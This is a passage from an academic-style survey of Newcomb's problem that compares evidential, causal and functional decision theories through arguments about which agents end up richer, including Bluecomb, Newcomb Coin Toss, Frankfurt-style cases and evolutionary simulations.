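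Wells argues in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that one version of the argument for EDT is circular. Its premise is that rational agents maximise average return. If "average return" means the expected return calculated from probabilities given the act, the premise assumes that EDT is correct, because that is the quantity EDT tells agents to maximise. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT end up richer than followers of CDT, and the best explanation is supposed to be that EDT gives better advice. This version doesn't assume EDT's formula, but it fails if something else explains the difference in wealth better.

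Huw Price has also defended the evidential side with an example from Michael Dummett. In 1954, Dummett imagined that whenever he said "Click!" before opening an envelope, it never contained a bill. He thought that after months of this, with no ordinary explanation, it would be rational to keep saying it. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!". Staying silent now dominates, because the envelope already either contains a bill or doesn't, and silence saves tuppence either way. But if bills cost enough on average, the person who pays to say "Click!" ends up richer than the person who stays silent.

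Price and Liu use the example to ask what causal decision theorists mean by a cause. If causes must come before their effects by definition, it is unclear why rational action should always respect that definition. If what counts as a cause depends on what it is rational to do, CDT can't settle cases in which people disagree about what is rational. This is a serious question about the foundations of CDT, but the example differs from Newcomb's problem. Dummett stipulated that the pattern had no other causal explanation, whereas in Newcomb's problem the agent's type influences both the forecast and the act.

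*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) lists Terry Horgan among the defenders of one-boxing. Horgan's 1981 argument instead relied on backtracking counterfactuals, which are statements about how the past would have differed if the present act had been different. On this reading, if the agent were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and the million would be there. One-boxing is then better even by the causal decision theorist's usual test, which asks what would happen if the agent acted otherwise. But Horgan does not think the argument from wealth settles the dispute.

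### Bluecomb

Wells uses a game called Bluecomb to offer a rival explanation of the one-boxers' wealth. The boxes are the same, but nobody makes a prediction. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if an observer yesterday judged the agent's eyes to be blue, and nothing otherwise. Blue, who has blue eyes, plays once a month and always takes one box. Green, who has green eyes, always takes both. Blue nearly always leaves with $1,000,000 and Green with $1,000.

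Blue is richer but chooses badly, because the second box would have added $1,000 every month. Green could not have done better. Wells then imagines an "insane theory" that recommends one-boxing in Bluecomb. Its followers mostly have blue eyes and are richer on average than people who follow sane advice. Nobody would credit the theory for that, because they are richer due to the observer favouring blue eyes.

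The same explanation fits Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor looks for a neural property, E, which most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. E is then the agent's type. One-boxers are richer because people with E usually get the chance to win a million and people without it usually don't. If that is the best explanation, the difference in wealth is not evidence about which act is rational.

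A defender of EDT can answer that people know the colour of their own eyes. Suppose the observer judges 90% of people correctly. A blue-eyed agent can then expect $900,000 from one-boxing and $901,000 from two-boxing. For a green-eyed agent, the figures are $100,000 and $101,000. The act gives the agent no further evidence about the box, because knowledge of eye colour screens it off. EDT therefore recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb, as Wells acknowledges. In Newcomb's problem, agents do not know whether they have E, so their act is still evidence about the box.

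Taking away the mirrors makes the difference plain. If the players did not know their eye colour, and blue-eyed people took one box far more often than others, EDT would recommend one-boxing. The game would then be Newcomb's problem with eye colour as the type. (Some philosophers argue that agents in the original problem can also detect their type, by noticing their own inclinations, an argument known as the tickle defence.)

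This answer shows that EDT is not the insane theory. But the inference to the best explanation still fails, because an uneven supply of full boxes would explain the one-boxers' wealth whether or not the players knew who was getting the full boxes. Ahmed and Price's version is stronger because it concerns what a chooser can foresee. Blue can foresee that two-boxing will bring more than one-boxing, whereas agents who don't know their type can foresee only that the one-boxers among them will mostly end up richer.

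### Did two-boxers have a chance at the million?

Causal decision theorists reply that two-boxers who left with $1,000 never had an opportunity to make more. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls this the "opportunity defence" and tests it against a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced into the debate about free will.

Jones is about to vote in the 2008 American presidential election by pressing M for McCain or O for Obama. A neurosurgeon called Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain that detects a certain pattern of activity. The pattern always occurs shortly before a decision to press M, though it does not guarantee one. If the chip detects it, Black will make Jones choose Obama. In this case the pattern does not occur, and Jones votes for Obama without interference. Philosophers who use such cases typically say that Jones had no opportunity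 to vote for McCain.

Ahmed then changes what the buttons do. M now does nothing, while O pays Jones $1,000. Black can no longer interfere with the choice, but if the chip detects the pattern, Black will arrange for Jones to receive $1,000,000 whichever button he presses. Jones knows all this. Pressing M corresponds to one-boxing and pressing O to two-boxing, and the payouts are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Jones presses O and gets $1,000.

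Ahmed argues that if Black's readiness to step in removed Jones's opportunity to vote for McCain, it also removed any opportunity to press M without getting the million. But nothing stopped Jones from pressing M. So Jones had an opportunity to get the million, and the opportunity defence fails.

A causal decision theorist can reply by defining opportunity more narrowly, so that Jones had an opportunity for an outcome only if some act open to him would have led to it, with everything the act doesn't cause held fixed. The pattern was absent when Jones pressed O, so pressing M would have brought him nothing. Ahmed accepts this but points out that the same definition gives Jones an opportunity to vote for McCain in the first case, because Black wasn't interfering then either. He therefore claims only that anyone who thinks Black took away that opportunity must give up the opportunity defence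 in the second case. This seems a small concession for defenders of CDT, who already define an agent's options by their effects and need no particular view of Frankfurt's examples.

Ahmed hopes to make two-boxing harder to defend with a moral version of the problem that he takes from William MacAskill. The transparent box contains a stick of gum, and the opaque box may contain a wish that would save a million terminally ill children. Ahmed thinks it reasonable to blame someone who takes both boxes for betting other people's lives on outwitting the predictor. The intuition is strong, but a causal decision theorist can explain the discomfort without agreeing that the agent deserves blame. Taking both boxes gains the agent only a stick of gum and is evidence that the children will not be saved, but leaving the gum would not have saved any of them.

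### Two long runs

Gallow brings the disagreement down to a choice of which averages to compare. The one-boxer Erica and the two-boxer Chloe can both use the same formula for their long runs:

CER(A | B) = Σ P(K | B) × V(A & K)

B is the act a player actually chooses, and it determines how often each dependency hypothesis, K, holds in that player's long run. A is the act whose average payout is being calculated, and CER is that average. For example, CER(one box | two boxes) is what one-boxing would earn on average in the long run a two-boxer faces. With 90% accuracy and the standard $1,000 in the transparent box, the formula gives four averages.

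| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Long run that a one-boxer faces** (million in 90% of rounds) | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| **Long run that a two-boxer faces** (million in 10% of rounds) | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares the players' long-run average winnings, as in EDT: $900,000 for the one-boxer and $101,000 for the two-boxer. Chloe at first compares the two choices under the same prediction, where two-boxing pays $1,000 more.

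The $100,000 is what a two-boxer would average by taking one box every time in rounds that the predictor prepared for a two-boxer. Nine times out of ten, the two-boxer would leave with nothing. The $901,000 is what a one-boxer would average by taking both boxes every time while still finding the million in 90% of rounds.

Erica objects that this kind of comparison is between a predictable player and an unpredictable one. If the predictor is as good as supposed, a person who repeatedly takes one box won't find it empty in 90% of rounds. Chloe can agree that such a series is unlikely, since she only wants to know what her choice added. But Erica has shown that the causal comparison relies on agents whom the predictor persistently gets wrong.

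Chloe eventually stops trying to equalise opportunities and distinguishes the money that players earn from the money the world gives them. On average, a one-boxer has $901,000 available and leaves $1,000 behind, while a two-boxer has $101,000 available and takes it all. Chloe concludes that the wealth a choice creates shows how rational it is, and that the final total is a poor guide.

Erica asks why she can't say that her choice raised her fortune by a million. Chloe answers with a version of the game in which the predictor pays the contents of the opaque box into the player's bank account the day before the choice. The player may not look at the balance and decides only whether to take the $1,000. In this version, turning it down adds nothing to the player's fortune. Erica would still turn it down, and she agrees that the two games are alike in every relevant way.

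Chloe also points out that the predictor could have made all its forecasts before the first round, so Erica's long-run wealth would already have been settled when she first left the $1,000 behind. Erica accepts that she didn't cause it. She still claims credit for the millions, because leaving the thousands behind is evidence that the millions are there. The bank account makes it hard to accept that she earned the money, but Erica doesn't have to claim that she did. She can say that she wants to be rich and chooses the act that goes with being rich.

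### A bet with advance notice

If wealth is a fair test, defenders of EDT should worry about games in which EDT agents end up poorer. Lewis's proof about pre-rewards doesn't rule out such games, because it covers only games in which one choice carries a large prize set in advance.

Frank Arntzenius proposed such a game in 2008. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their matches. Before each match, the agent must bet either on the Yankees, to win $1 or lose $2, or on the Red Sox, to win $2 or lose $1. Before the agent chooses, a perfect predictor tells the agent whether the bet will win.

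An agent who is told "you will win" can expect to gain $2 by betting on the Red Sox or $1 by betting on the Yankees, and one who is told "you will lose" can expect to lose $1 on the Red Sox or $2 on the Yankees. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox in either case. But the Red Sox lose nine matches out of ten, so an agent who always bets on them loses 70 cents per match on average, while one who always bets on the Yankees gains 70 cents. Arntzenius took CDT to recommend the Yankees, assuming the agent has no opinion about which bet they will make.

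Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent and averages over the wrong population of acts. Before hearing the predictor, the agent should expect the Yankees to do better, but EDT doesn't yet recommend the Red Sox. After the agent hears the predictor, EDT recommends the Red Sox, and among people who received the same message, those who bet on the Red Sox do better. Wells accepts this criticism. The argument seems to work only if the agent's information changes halfway through.

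### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells designed another game to avoid this fault and to give everyone the same opportunities. In the basic version, a fair coin flip determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must take the box but can choose to take it for free or pay $3,000. On average, taking it for free gains $1,000 and paying loses $2,000, so nobody should pay.

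The full version, Newcomb Coin Toss, adds a reliable predictor and a light. After the coin toss determines what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box or take it for free. If the box holds the cheque and the forecast is "free", the predictor turns the light on. If the box holds the bill and the forecast is "buy", the predictor leaves the light off. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses another fair coin to decide whether to turn the light on. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

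The light depends on both the contents and the forecast, so once the agent has seen it, the forecast becomes evidence about the contents. Suppose that the predictor is perfect and the light is on. If the agent buys, the predictor must have forecast "buy", and with that forecast a bill would have kept the light off. The box must therefore contain the cheque, and buying it brings $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If the agent takes the box for free, the forecast must have been "free". With that forecast, a cheque always turns the light on and a bill does so half the time, so the chance of a cheque is two in three. The average is

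2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 = $2,667.

When the light is off, the same reasoning gives a certain loss of $4,000 for taking the box for free and an average loss of $3,667 for buying it.

| What the agent knows | Take the box for free | Buy the box |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing about the light** | $1,000 | −$2,000 |
| **The light is on** | $2,667 | $3,000 |
| **The light is off** | −$4,000 | −$3,667 |

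EDT therefore recommends buying after either signal. Wells gets the same ranking with a 99% accurate predictor. When the light is on, the values are $2,900 for buying and $2,700 for not buying. When it is off, they are −$3,700 and −$3,900.

An EDT agent can work out in advance that if it looks at the light, it will buy the box and lose $2,000 on average. If it pays $2,000 not to look, it will take the box for free and lose only $1,000 on average, so it pays. A CDT agent looks at the light without charge and takes the box for free whatever the light shows, because buying costs $3,000 and doesn't change the contents. It gains $1,000 per round on average, $2,000 more than the EDT agent. Wells blames EDT for the difference, since the same fair coin fills the box for everyone.

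An evidentialist could object that EDT agents lose only because they can't commit themselves in advance. If they could give someone else written instructions, they would choose "look, then take the box for free" and do as well as CDT agents. Wells replies that CDT agents can't commit themselves either and yet do better, so this inability can't explain the difference. Defenders of CDT should welcome this reply but be a little wary of it, because in Newcomb's problem CDT agents wish they could have committed themselves before the examination, while EDT agents do well without any commitment.

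The averages in the table conceal something odd. Buying is better when the light is on and better when it is off, yet it is $3,000 worse overall. This is possible because the two groups see different lights. With a perfect predictor, agents who look and then buy see the light on in a quarter of rounds, and agents who look and then take the box for free see it on in three quarters:

¼ × $3,000 − ¾ × $3,667 = −$2,000

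¾ × $2,667 − ¼ × $4,000 = $1,000.

EDT compares agents who have seen the same light, since the agent knows which light it saw, while CDT compares agents with the same contents in the box, since the agent cannot change them. Each theory's comparison therefore favours its own choice, even here, where everyone has an equal chance of a cheque.

### Ahmed's reply to Wells

Ahmed rejects Wells's argument on three grounds in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (*Mind*, 2020). First, Wells has not described a single decision problem in which EDT agents do worse with the same opportunities. Second, Wells's example could stand for any of four decision problems, and in each of them EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents, though they typically have better opportunities. Third, in a different case, CDT agents have the same opportunities as EDT agents and end up poorer.

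The central complaint, as Weatherson explains it, is that the EDT agent and the CDT agent don't face the same choice at the first stage of Newcomb Coin Toss. Each expects to follow its own theory later, so they have different evidence about what will happen if they look at the light. Isaacs and Levinstein, who are critics of EDT, side with Ahmed on this point.

Weatherson does not think the complaint helps EDT. In Newcomb's problem, too, the CDT agent expects an empty box and the EDT agent expects a full one. If different expectations make it unfair to compare the agents' wealth, the original argument against CDT is unfair as well.

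This works against any argument that compares the followers of one theory with the followers of another. An evidentialist might instead consider a single undecided agent who compares two acts on the same evidence. For such an agent, one-boxing still has the better average in Newcomb's problem. In Wells's game, paying the fee is also the better act for anybody who expects to buy the box after looking. Weatherson notes that a CDT agent who expected to turn into an EDT agent would pay it too. Newcomb's problem then still supports EDT, but the evidentialist has given up the simple appeal to who ends up rich, which in Wells's game is still the CDT agent.

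### Wealth as evidence for a theory

Isaacs and Levinstein turn the taunt against EDT with a case without a predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin to decide whether their captive, John, is freed (heads) or tortured (tails). In each of two rounds, John sees a red or green light. The light is green 90% of the time if the coin landed heads, and red 90% of the time if it landed tails. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to guarantee that any later light is also red. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and John is sure that he always makes the same decision when he sees red.

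If John isn't someone who pays, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is, the light may be red only because he paid earlier, so it is weaker evidence of torture. In a version that Isaacs and Levinstein work out exactly, the chance falls to about 86.7%. EDT therefore recommends paying, provided John minds torture enough. But the coin has already landed, and people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't.

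If one counts captives, payers are a dollar or two poorer and no safer. They look better off only if one counts sightings of a red light, because they see more red lights that mean nothing. It is hard to see why anyone should count that way, so this case is more awkward for EDT than Newcomb's problem.

Weatherson's own example, a signalling game, avoids Ahmed's complaint against Wells. The agent sees a fair coin land and then publicly chooses Up or Down. A demon has already predicted what the agent plans to choose on heads and on tails. It can't see the coin, but it sees the choice and guesses how the coin landed. If the choice reveals nothing about the coin, the demon guesses at random. The payoffs are as follows, in units of value.

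| Coin and choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads, Up** | 40 | 400 |
| **Heads, Down** | 0 | 0 |
| **Tails, Up** | 40 | 28 |
| **Tails, Down** | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends Up. After tails, an agent who acts as predicted gets 44 for Down, because the demon can then tell how the coin landed. The agent gets an average of 34 for Up, because the demon then has to guess. EDT therefore recommends Down after tails, and an EDT agent gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, or 42 on average.

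Defenders of CDT disagree among themselves about such cases, in which neither act dominates. Weatherson uses a version that Gallow defends, which also takes into account what each act would pay if the demon had predicted the other one. These payoffs are 40 for Up and 22 for Down. Since 34 + 40 is greater than 22 + 44, this theory recommends Up. Its followers choose Up whatever the coin shows, the demon can only guess, and they average

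(40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

They do about three times as well as EDT agents. Both kinds of agent have the same evidence when the coin lands tails, so different expectations can't explain the result.

But Weatherson isn't arguing that Gallow's theory is right. The payoff of 400 is available only after heads, and the two theories disagree only about what to do after tails. Yet if that payoff fell below 60, EDT agents would be the richer ones. Which theory's agents end up richer can therefore depend on a number that has no bearing on the choice the theories disagree about. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also denies that the evidentialists' expected riches vindicate EDT, arguing that their success in Newcomb problems doesn't generalise.

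An evidentialist can reply that EDT does better, by 44 to 34, once the coin has landed tails, and that only the evidence available at the time of choice should count. The same reply worked against Arntzenius. Schwarz objects that it brings back the circularity Wells found, because judging rules by the returns an agent can expect, given the act and the evidence at the time, is already judging them by EDT.

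Schwarz thinks the causal side has no better argument. He would compare only agents with the same amount in the opaque box, which makes two-boxers the winners, but he admits he can't justify this to someone who doesn't already share his view. He thinks arguments from wealth always beg the question, because each side has its own idea of when two people face the same choice. That seems right about Newcomb's problem, where both sides accept the averages and disagree only about which agents to compare.

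Weatherson draws a narrower conclusion. Both EDT and Gallow's theory are about what an agent should do from the present moment on, whereas the agents' total wealth reflects which theory would have been best to adopt at the start. He leaves open whether the argument from wealth might support a theory that evaluates the agent's decision rule from that earlier standpoint.

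## The view that the type or the rule of choice is what should be judged

If one-boxers owe their wealth to the disposition they had when the predictor examined them, perhaps a theory of rationality should judge that disposition. On a disposition-based theory, an act is rational if it comes from the disposition that would serve the agent best, counting the effects of other people detecting it. An agent facing a good predictor does best if disposed to take one box, so taking one box is rational on this view, even though the act doesn't put any money in the box.

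David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) and Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" take this approach. According to Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), they respond to cases like blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma with a twin. Somebody known to refuse every blackmailer seldom receives a threat, though refusing hurts them if one does arrive. In the twin case, two prisoners who reason identically must each confess or stay silent. If both stay silent, they get one year each, and if both confess, they get five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. Whatever the other does, each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by confessing, but if both confess for this reason, they each serve five years instead of one. The twin's choice plays the part that the prediction plays in Newcomb's problem.

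Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, from 2010, evaluates the calculation an agent carries out, which is more abstract than a disposition. The question is what that calculation should output, given that others may have carried out or modelled the same one. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) presents the theory's successor, functional decision theory (FDT), as a rival to both CDT and EDT. Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) defended FDT in a philosophy journal. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, whereas a CDT agent asks which physical act would.

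### A lesion and a predictor

Yudkowsky's argument for treating predictors as special compares Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which smoking is harmless. A lesion causes a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000, so the numbers match those in Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor. CDT recommends smoking in the lesion case and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The simplest form of EDT recommends not smoking and taking one box.

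A CDT agent that could make binding promises in advance would promise to take one box, because the predictor would detect the promise and fill the box. It would not promise to refrain from smoking, because that would cost it $1,000 and have no effect on the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the two problems differ in a way that matters to the choice, since a predictor models how the agent reasons and a lesion doesn't. FDT therefore recommends taking one box and smoking.

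A causal decision theorist can explain the agent's answers more simply. The promise to one-box comes during Burgess's first stage, when it can still affect what is in the box, whereas the lesion is there before either promise.

### How FDT works out the choice

Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they calculate the same function, not because either one affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both calculators "subjunctively depend" on that function, and they think an agent and an accurate predictor are related in the same way. The predictor has a good enough model of the agent's procedure to get the same answer, even if it isn't a copy of the agent.

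In the notation used for EDT and CDT, FDT's formula can be written as

W(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ ‖ the procedure outputs A) × V(Sᵢ & A)

The double bar marks a supposition. The agent imagines its procedure giving output A, changes whatever depends on that output, and leaves everything else as it was. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the calculation has four steps:

1. The agent includes its own decision procedure in its picture of the world, as a function whose output it doesn't yet know.
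2. It works out what depends on the output. Its own act does, and so does the prediction, because the predictor modelled the procedure.
3. It supposes that the output is "one box". The box is then 99% likely to be full, and the expected payout is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
4. It supposes that the output is "two boxes". The box is then 1% likely to be full, and the expected payout is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

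The procedure then outputs "one box". EDT gives the same two figures, but by treating the act as evidence. The difference shows in the smoking case, where an FDT agent leaves the probability of cancer unchanged when it imagines smoking.

One objection is that an FDT agent should take both boxes, because it knows it will one-box and can therefore be 99% sure that the opaque box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agent can't consider taking both boxes without considering a different output from its procedure. A predictor who models the procedure would have foreseen that output, so in the situation the agent imagines, the opaque box is probably empty. The agent assumes that an accurate forecast of its choice would have been different if the choice were different, but it doesn't believe that its choice sends a signal back in time.

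### What becomes of a departure

On this account, a person who seems to be a one-boxing type may take both boxes for one of two reasons. If the person's procedure led to the choice, it was a two-boxing procedure all along, and a predictor who modelled it correctly would have left the opaque box empty. The person acted according to type, though the type was hard to see from outside. If the procedure selected one box and something interfered, the departure from type was real but accidental. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a cosmic ray striking the agent's brain.

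The earlier figures show what such accidents are worth. Suppose again that the predictor reads 98% of types correctly and that agents act in line with their types 95% of the time, and now treat every failure to do so as an accident. A one-boxing procedure then brings

0.98 × $1,000,000 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $980,050

on average, and a two-boxing procedure brings

0.02 × $1,000,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $20,950.

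Of the agents with a one-boxing procedure, 4.9% leave with $1,001,000, but as before, nobody can plan on joining them.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this undermines the dominance argument for two-boxing. They compare changing the act while holding the prediction fixed to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. Schwarz replies that CDT requires imagining an agent who acts against the prediction, but not necessarily against their own procedure. When a causal decision theorist imagines a two-boxer taking one box, the procedure also outputs one-boxing and the predictor has made a mistake, which is possible because the predictor is only 99% accurate.

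FDT has more trouble with impossible suppositions than CDT does. If its procedure outputs "one box" in this problem, then the claim that it outputs "two boxes" is mathematically false. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. Schwarz points out that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would therefore be empty, but it would also contain a million, and a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people reason sensibly about mathematical claims that may turn out to be false. But they admit that they have no general method for finding out what depends on a procedure's output, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

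Schwarz suggests that the agent could avoid this problem by supposing "I am the kind of agent who takes two boxes here", which is an ordinary possibility, since such agents exist. That would turn FDT back into something like a disposition-based theory. This seems enough for Newcomb's problem, because the prediction concerns only one agent's type.

### The submitted program

Now suppose that each participant writes and submits a computer program to choose for them. The predictor studies the program and prepares the box, and then the program chooses. Followers of all three theories, even CDT, will submit a program that takes one box, because the predictor has not yet prepared the box when they submit the program.

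Defenders of one-boxing then argue that a person in the deliberation room is like a program that somebody has already submitted. If it was right to submit one-boxing code, it is right to take one box. Two-boxers reject only the last step. They agree that the one-boxing program is the winning type, but they judge a decision only by what it causes, and the person in the room is no longer submitting a program.

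The usual reply is that one can't submit one program and run another. This is true of programs, but it doesn't settle what a person should do. If people must act on the dispositions they already have, advice given while they deliberate seems to come too late. If they can still choose either way, they aren't much like a program that has already been submitted.

FDT has a better answer: deliberating is how the program runs. The person's reasoning in the room produces the output, so they don't start with a fixed output and then decide whether to obey it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that CDT faces the same puzzle about control. A deterministic agent can perform only one act, yet a causal decision theorist tells it to imagine performing others. If that is legitimate, they see no reason why the agent shouldn't also imagine its procedure giving another output. A two-boxer will reply that imagining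 another output, unlike imagining another act, requires imagining that the predictor did something different in the past.

A reader's comment under MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) identifies where FDT and CDT disagree. Both theories recommend building the same kind of agent for this problem. According to the comment, the right act under FDT is whatever that agent would do, whereas CDT evaluates the agent's act separately.

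### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) diagram this difference in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has points for the act, the prediction and the payout, with arrows from causes to effects. A mechanised graph adds a point for the mechanism behind each of them. The mechanism behind the act is the agent's decision rule. One arrow runs from the rule to the act, and another to the mechanism behind the prediction, because the predictor bases its prediction on the rule.

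CDT evaluates an act by setting it from outside, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the act. The prediction stays as it was, so two-boxing has the higher expected payoff. If the agent sets the rule instead, both the act and the prediction change, and one-boxing has the higher expected payoff. EDT treats the act as evidence about the rule, and so about the prediction, without cutting any arrows.

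A policy is a complete set of decision rules, covering what to do in response to anything the agent might observe. In the standard problem the agent observes nothing useful before choosing, so the only policies are to take one box or both. The distinction between policies and acts matters more when the agent can see something relevant. For example, an agent following FDT leaves the $1,000 behind even if both boxes are transparent and full.

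MacDermott and colleagues compare six theories, four of which matter most here.

| Theory | What the agent supposes | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | It learns what its act is | One box | Stay silent |
| **CDT** | Something outside sets its act | Two boxes | Confess |
| **CDT applied to policies** | Something outside sets its policy | One box | Confess |
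| **FDT** | Its policy changes wherever anyone runs it | One box | Stay silent |

The third row shows that one-boxing doesn't require reasoning about mathematical impossibilities. If the agent evaluates policies, ordinary physical causation is enough, because the policy influences the predictor. FDT's special kind of dependence makes a difference only in the twin case, where changing one prisoner's policy has no physical effect on the other's.

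Two experiments illustrate the two causal calculations. In the first, an experimenter randomly assigns acts in a way the predictor couldn't have foreseen. Many participants then act against their type, the box is full equally often in both groups, and the two-boxers average $1,000 more. In the second, the experimenter randomly assigns policies before the examination. With a 99% accurate predictor, the one-boxers average $979,000 more.

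A causal decision theorist can accept both results. But the second experiment has to begin before the predictor looks, so someone already deliberating can't learn from the graph which experiment to care about.

### An evolutionary test

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulates something close to the second experiment. The population consists of 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half FDT. In each generation, every agent plays 100 rounds against a predictor who predicts its choice correctly 99% of the time. The large prize is 10,000 and the small one 1,000. Both boxes are transparent, and an agent who finds the large prize missing takes the small one. After each generation, 1% of the agents reproduce, with high earners more likely to do so, and 1% die, with low earners more likely to die. Another 0.1% switch to a random type.

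An FDT agent averages 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 per round, and a CDT agent averages 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. FDT soon takes over, even in a population that starts out entirely CDT. When Topper drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs, with the predictor's accuracy as low as 68.9%. If accuracy is too low for the prizes on offer, FDT agents also take both boxes and have no advantage.

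Topper also had agents play a one-off prisoner's dilemma after receiving a signal of the opponent's type. When the signal is right 90% of the time, FDT agents cooperate only with opponents who look like FDT agents. In the first generation they average 6.8 points, against 6.1 for agents who always defect, as CDT agents do, and 3.1 for agents who always cooperate. When the signal is right only 60% of the time, FDT agents always defect too. They begin to gain ground when it is right about 65% of the time.

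Topper's simulations measure which type earns the most, because agents keep their type for a whole generation, the predictor reads that type, and selection rewards total earnings. A causal decision theorist would have predicted the same winner, so the experiment doesn't settle the argument among philosophers that Topper hoped it would. The simulations also can't show that FDT is better than EDT, since Topper left EDT out because of its problems and unpopularity.

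The model also leaves out the agent that matters most for departures from the predicted type, a mutant that the predictor takes for a one-boxer as often as it does an FDT agent, but that takes both boxes when they are full. This mutant would average 0.99 × 11,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10,900 and spread at the expense of FDT. Topper's predictor rules it out by detecting every type's final choice with the same accuracy. Real predictors of people might have to keep learning to spot such mimics.

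Schwarz doubts that evolution needs FDT to produce agents who cooperate or resist blackmail, because it could instead give CDT agents different desires. If a prisoner cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own, staying silent is at least as good for her as confessing, whatever the twin does. If a blackmailer's victim is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, refusing is rational under CDT. These agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like it practically never arise. Topper thinks they are common in a weaker form, since people can partly see how trustworthy others are and treat them accordingly.

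### Which processes count as running the procedure

FDT recommends one-boxing only if the prediction depends on the agent's procedure, and many good predictions don't. MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English both, and that the predictor bases its prediction on nationality. Or the predictor may know the agent's favourite colour and have painted the transparent box to match. Neither method runs or models the agent's reasoning, so FDT would seem to treat the correlation like the one between smoking and cancer and recommend taking both boxes. The same is true of Neal's predictor if it relies on age and past grades, so FDT may recommend two-boxing in the versions of the problem that are easiest to build.

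MacAskill considers this a serious failure, since the intuition for one-boxing didn't seem to depend on how the predictor works. Several readers replied that two-boxing is the right answer here, because taking one box doesn't make anyone Scottish. Abram Demski, a defender of FDT, proposed separating problems where the act is only evidence about the prediction from problems where the prediction depends on the decision procedure.

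That is a consistent position, but it weakens the appeal to wealth. One-boxers will be richer on average in the nationality case too, because more of them are Scottish. An FDT agent who takes both boxes there has to explain the one-boxers' wealth much as Wells explains it in Bluecomb, by saying they were luckier in what the predictor was looking for.

MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a lesion and a predictor. One could make a simple physical process gradually more complicated until it was modelling the agent, and at some point FDT's advice would suddenly switch. Demski answers that any theory that recommends the option with the highest expected value will sometimes switch its advice after a tiny change.

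The line matters less than it seems to because the prizes differ so much in size. Let p be the agent's probability that the forecast depends on the agent's procedure, and suppose that otherwise the contents of the box do not depend on it. The expected gain from one-boxing is then p × $1,000,000 − $1,000, as in the suspected trapdoor case. An FDT agent should therefore take one box if it thinks the probability that the predictor modelled its reasoning is greater than one in a thousand.

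This helps only if there is a fact to be uncertain about, and MacAskill doubts that there is. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means "minus" there, the calculator works out the negative of each sum. If it marks positive numbers, the calculator does the same sums as ours in a different notation. MacAskill argues that nothing in the machine determines which reading is correct. Whether a predictor ran the agent's procedure would then also depend on how we chose to read its states, and on a loose enough reading, some part of the American economy might count as running it too.

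One reader answered that the two calculators match each other exactly, so it doesn't matter whether we call their procedures the same. If a simulation prints "une boîte" where the agent says "one box", we can translate. In Newcomb's problem the predictor's own conduct shows how to translate, because it fills the box after one result and leaves it empty after the other. This answer handles differences of notation, but it leaves open how rough a model can be before it stops being a model of the agent's procedure, and real predictors would mostly have rough models. Demski concedes that this is a big challenge, but thinks we already need an account of which computations a physical system runs, for example to judge whether an organism is suffering.

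### Whether FDT changes the question

Even with a clear account of procedures, FDT might answer a different question from CDT and EDT. MacAskill compares decision theory with chess, where checkmate is the standard for winning and "don't bring your queen out too early" is advice that helps a player meet it. He takes CDT and EDT to be standards for judging acts. But the case for FDT is mostly that its followers do well over time, which is a reason to adopt a procedure.

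MacAskill proposes applying CDT to everything separately, which gives the familiar verdict that one-boxing is the better disposition and two-boxing the better act. He adds that the best decision procedure depends on the world an agent lives in and how much it can calculate. He himself follows rough rules of thumb, and is glad not to run CDT, EDT or FDT.

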